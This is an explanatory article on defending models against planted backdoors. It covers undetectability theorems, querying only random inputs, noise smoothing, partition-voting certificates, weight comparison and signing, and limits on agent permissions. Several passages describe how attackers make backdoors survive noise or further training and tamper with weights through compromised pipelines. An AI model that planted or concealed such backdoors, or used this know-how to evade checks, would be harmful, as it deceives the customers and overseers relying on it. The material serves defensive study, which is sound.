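The run-time guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Their attacker makes a trigger by adding a secret vector to an input, and the result may not resemble any input from the ordinary source. A new model trained on ordinary inputs may be unreliable on such triggers, so its disagreement with the suspect model would be weak evidence that an input is a trigger.

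Kaneko's theorem doesn't conflict with the Fourier construction either. The secret vector in that construction affects the network through the random hidden weights, and the training labels can be untampered. The labels therefore contain no information about the vector, and a defender who retrained with them and fresh random numbers would get a clean network.

The result of Pichler and colleagues is compatible with the successes in the TrojAI programme, because teams there had labelled models with the same kinds of backdoor as the hidden ones. These examples gave them knowledge of the attack that a universal detector would lack. The result would also help explain why a method that won one round often failed in the next, when the models and backdoors had changed.

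## Protection that does not depend on detection

A seventh detector might still find a backdoor that six published detectors have missed. The undetectability theorems rule this out for the networks they cover, provided the hardness assumptions are true. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor, a conclusion that failed defences alone can't support. They called for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

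### Asking only random questions

Or Zamir was only expressing a hope when he compared this kind of protection to hand sanitiser. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that it is possible for some kinds of data, using a method that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

A user can sometimes get correct answers from a faulty program without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeps only the last two digits of the result, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 68, and runs the program on 37 + 68, which gives 05, and on 45 − 68, which gives 77. The user then runs it on 05 + 77 and gets 82, the right answer. All three results are correct more than half the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with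 new random numbers and take the most common final result.

A backdoored model is also right on nearly all inputs, but the attacker has chosen the inputs on which it is wrong. A defender who queries the model only on random inputs will almost never query a trigger.

Suppose a bank uses a model to set credit limits from income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The correct limit is 10 + 3 × income + 2 × savings. The bank doesn't know this formula but knows that the rule is roughly linear. An applicant with income 2 and savings 3 should get a limit of 22, but this application is a trigger, so the model returns 90. The bank can avoid querying the model on this exact application.

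1. It draws a random applicant, say (8, 6), and the model returns 46.
2. It draws another point on the line that runs from (2, 3) through (8, 6), say (6, 5), and the model returns 38.
3. It extends the line back to the real applicant. The two random points are three steps and two steps away from (2, 3), so the limit changes by 8 per step, and the answer is 38 − 2 × 8 = 22.

In general, if the random points $x$ and $x'$ lie at distances $r$ and $r'$ from the real input, the estimate is

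$$\frac{r\,f(x') - r'f(x)}{r - r'}$$

The method used for the faulty program would not work here, because subtracting (8, 6) from (2, 3) leaves an applicant with an income of −6, and nobody has reason to trust the model on such an input. If the bank instead queries two points on a line, each query on its own is a uniformly random applicant. For this to hold, the bank has to favour the far end of the line when it draws the second point, because there is more space there.

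The attacker may still have corrupted some of the points the bank draws, so the bank repeats the procedure and takes the median. It also discards pairs of points too close together to give a reliable line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the model is badly wrong on at most 1% of inputs, at most 32% of the remaining pairs contain a bad answer, which is too few to corrupt the median.

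Small errors are harder to deal with. If the model returned 47 and 37 instead of 46 and 38, the bank would calculate a limit of 17, so errors of 1 would grow to an error of 5. With many features, both random points usually lie near the far end of the line, close to each other and far from the real input, so errors grow much more. For $n$ features, the theorem guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ if the model is normally accurate to within $\delta/20n$. With 1,000 features, a tolerance of one unit requires a model accurate to within 0.00005 units.

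If the defender also has trusted labelled examples and the noise in their labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth from about $n$ to about $n^{0.9}$. It also makes the errors average to zero, whereas in the basic version an attacker can still push an answer up or down within the tolerance.

The method also works for polynomials, but it needs more points on each line and the errors grow much faster. For a quadratic rule with 100 features, the guarantee allows an error to grow by a factor of about four billion.

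### Rebuilding a model from its outline

If every feature is yes-or-no, a defender can sometimes clean the whole model at once. Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which checks whether an odd or even number of certain bits are set. Suppose that every parity's weight in the true rule is either zero or at least 0.3 in size. If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, each of its weights is within 0.1 of the true one. Parities with nonzero weight in the true rule then have weights of at least 0.2 in size in the suspect model, while the rest have at most 0.1.

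The defender can use the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query the model and find the parities with large weights. They then discard those weights and estimate new ones from trusted labelled examples. Only the list of parities comes from the suspect model, and any sufficiently accurate model would give the same list, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

This method works for shallow decision trees, among other rules. It takes polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the standard way to learn such a tree from random examples takes quasi-polynomial time. The speed advantage matters because a defender with enough data and computing power can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one.

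### What the true answers must look like

Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which a defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also require the correct answers to follow a simple rule and the inputs to be spread uniformly over a known range. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat these conditions as assumptions about the world, because the attacker controls the model but not the data. Christiano and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in their game, where the attacker picks the source of inputs but the trigger is chosen at random.

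Ordinary image and language tasks probably don't meet these conditions. A uniformly random grid of pixels looks like static, so a model's answer to it doesn't show how the model should classify a photograph. Two photographs of cats don't determine what lies further along the line through them, and there is no obvious straight line through two sentences. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader families of real data have the structure the method needs.

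Some assumption about the distribution of the data is unavoidable. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that if the data can have any distribution, querying a model is essentially no more useful than having random labelled examples. Cleaning a suspect model would then be no easier than training a new one.

### Averaging over noise

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proposes a defence that doesn't need a linear rule. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs are hard to tell apart, so the averages are similar. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed model $\bar h$ satisfies

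$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

whatever the attacker has done to the original model.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a trigger changes 100 of them by 0.01 each. The trigger's length is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01^2} = 0.1$, so with $\sigma = 1$ it can change the output by at most 0.38. Noise that strong would make most pictures unrecognisable, but the constant $e\sqrt 2 \approx 3.84$ is larger than necessary. Calculating the total variation distance between the two sets of noisy copies gives a constant of about 0.8, so $\sigma = 0.2$ would limit the change almost as tightly.

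The noise also makes the model less accurate. Under certain conditions on the data, the theorem limits the added error to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ on average, where $d$ is the number of input values and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. This limit is too loose to be much use for images. If the correct answer is −1 for some pictures and 1 for others, $L$ is at least $2/\sqrt d$, because no two pictures are more than $\sqrt d$ apart. The limit is then at least $4\sigma$, or 0.8 when $\sigma = 0.2$, while the largest possible error is 2. The actual added error may be much smaller, and the defender can measure it on test data.

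The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or encode a signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor that keeps working unless the defender adds enough noise to ruin the model.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker makes the model wrong on every input near a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose model has a secret list of people it never flags for fraud. The attacker can make the model wrong on one person's tax return and on every similar return. The model's answers on all the noisy copies are then wrong, and so is their average. Overall accuracy hardly falls, because similar returns are a tiny share of all returns. The line method avoids this by querying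 points from the whole range of inputs.

### When further training changes nothing

Customers often train a delivered model further on their own data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can stop this from removing a backdoor. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. The slope of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to this slope, so it leaves the network unchanged, however long the customer trains and however they measure error.

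The theorem has little bearing on ordinary fine-tuning. Its proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. Even without the extra copies, the gradients in such networks are zero almost everywhere, so developers rarely train them by gradient descent. Anyone reading the weights would also notice three identical copies.

The signature backdoor poses the same problem in a more realistic way. On ordinary inputs, its checker always outputs a negative value, which a ReLU unit turns into zero. The gradients for the checker's weights are then also zero, so further training on such inputs does not change them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made equally persistent.

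### Outvoting poisoned examples

An organisation that trains its own model on untrusted data has more options because it controls the training. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) describe a certified defence, which guarantees that a prediction will not change however an attacker poisons a limited number of training examples.

The defender splits the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's contents. The defender then trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

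Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 34 vote for "stop sign" and 16 for "speed limit". If an attacker inserts eight poisoned images, the vote is 26 to 24 at worst, and the answer is still "stop sign". A ninth could produce a tie, so the prediction is certified against eight insertions. An altered image may move to a different part, so each alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion, and the guarantee covers only four alterations.

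In 2020, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of all test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Nine images are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the attacks by Qi and colleagues normally used 150 mislabelled images. Splitting the training set into more parts would limit the attacker's influence further, but each model would have less data. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on 1,000 images instead of 50,000.

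Later work has improved on this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces a scheme that uses each part of the data to train several models, following a planned pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers attackers who can only change labels. The original certificate assumes that one poisoned example can give an attacker full control of a model's prediction. If the defender can prove that each model would withstand two changed labels, an attacker in the stop-sign example needs 27 changes to force a tie, instead of nine. With robust models, a few large parts can therefore give a better guarantee than many small ones. However, the method for calculating exact certificates applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

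Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

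### Certifying against the trigger as well

A vote certificate applies to one input, which may contain a trigger. If models trained on clean data would vote 34 to 16 for "stop sign" even when the sign has a sticker on it, eight poisoned images can't change the result. But the sticker might mislead even models trained on clean data. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the defence covers backdoors only if we assume that the trigger doesn't work without poisoning.

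More recent certificates cover the poisoned data and the trigger together. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train models on random samples of the data and add noise to the features, the labels and the test input. They set separate limits on how many examples the attacker changes, how far each example's features and label move, and how large the trigger is. They calculate how much an attack within those limits can shift the distribution of noisy data. If the shift is small enough, the attack can't change the prediction, whatever learning algorithm the defender uses.

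*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines partition voting with noise on the test input. Its calculations come from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they do not show how well the approach would work on large models. As with smoothing, the guarantee does not cover triggers larger than the assumed limit.

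None of these certificates would help the bank that buys its loan model from a dishonest firm, because they require the defender, or someone the defender trusts, to do the training.

### Evidence from outside the model

A customer who can't learn enough from the model itself can ask for evidence of its origin. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. An edit like Lazarus would stand out because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights more broadly.

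This comparison works less well against the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, because it may reveal a change without showing that it is harmful. Customers could still protect themselves by refusing every change the supplier can't explain. But if the original trainer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare with.

Customers also need to know that they are comparing against the right original. A developer can digitally sign a file of weights before publishing it. Changing even one weight makes the signature invalid, so customers can detect any later tampering without knowing anything about backdoors. But the signature doesn't protect against a backdoor planted before signing, whether by the developer or by an attacker who broke into the developer's systems. Microsoft notes that an attacker could alter the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or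 storage system, which puts models built in-house at risk too.

Customers could also demand evidence about the training. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Zamir suggested that a training company could supply a proof that it did nothing suspicious. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a computer ran a given program correctly, but such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training to rule out the Fourier backdoor.

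Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to secure those numbers. The customer can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together. In a simple version of the joint method, each server commits to a secret random bit before any server reveals one. The servers then add the bits and keep 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. The result is random even if only one server is honest, because the others can't change their bits after seeing its random bit.

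For the Fourier network, a customer could draw the hidden weights and check that the finished network contains them. This would prevent the trainer from planting the secret layers, but the customer would still need a proof that the trainer computed the output weights honestly.

Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training. They also require an agreed training procedure, so they suit a customer who is only renting computing power. A customer who also pays for expertise may have no agreed procedure to check the training against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. Even if the training is verified, poisoned data would still produce a poisoned model.

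The undetectability proofs differ in which of this evidence they allow the defender.

| Backdoor | What the defender has | What the defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Queries to the original and backdoored models | The weights of either model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier and ReLU networks | All the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer reports | Assurance that the trainer didn't choose those numbers |
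| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of the original and altered models | A trustworthy account of why the weights changed |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | A first-layer matrix from a trusted source of randomness |

Even without this evidence, an organisation can limit what a backdoored model can do. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends granting only the permissions a task needs, running any code they write in an isolated environment and restricting outgoing network traffic. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. These measures can contain an agent that tries to download and run an attacker's program. They are less useful when the model's answer itself causes the harm, as when the bank's model approves a loan it should have refused.
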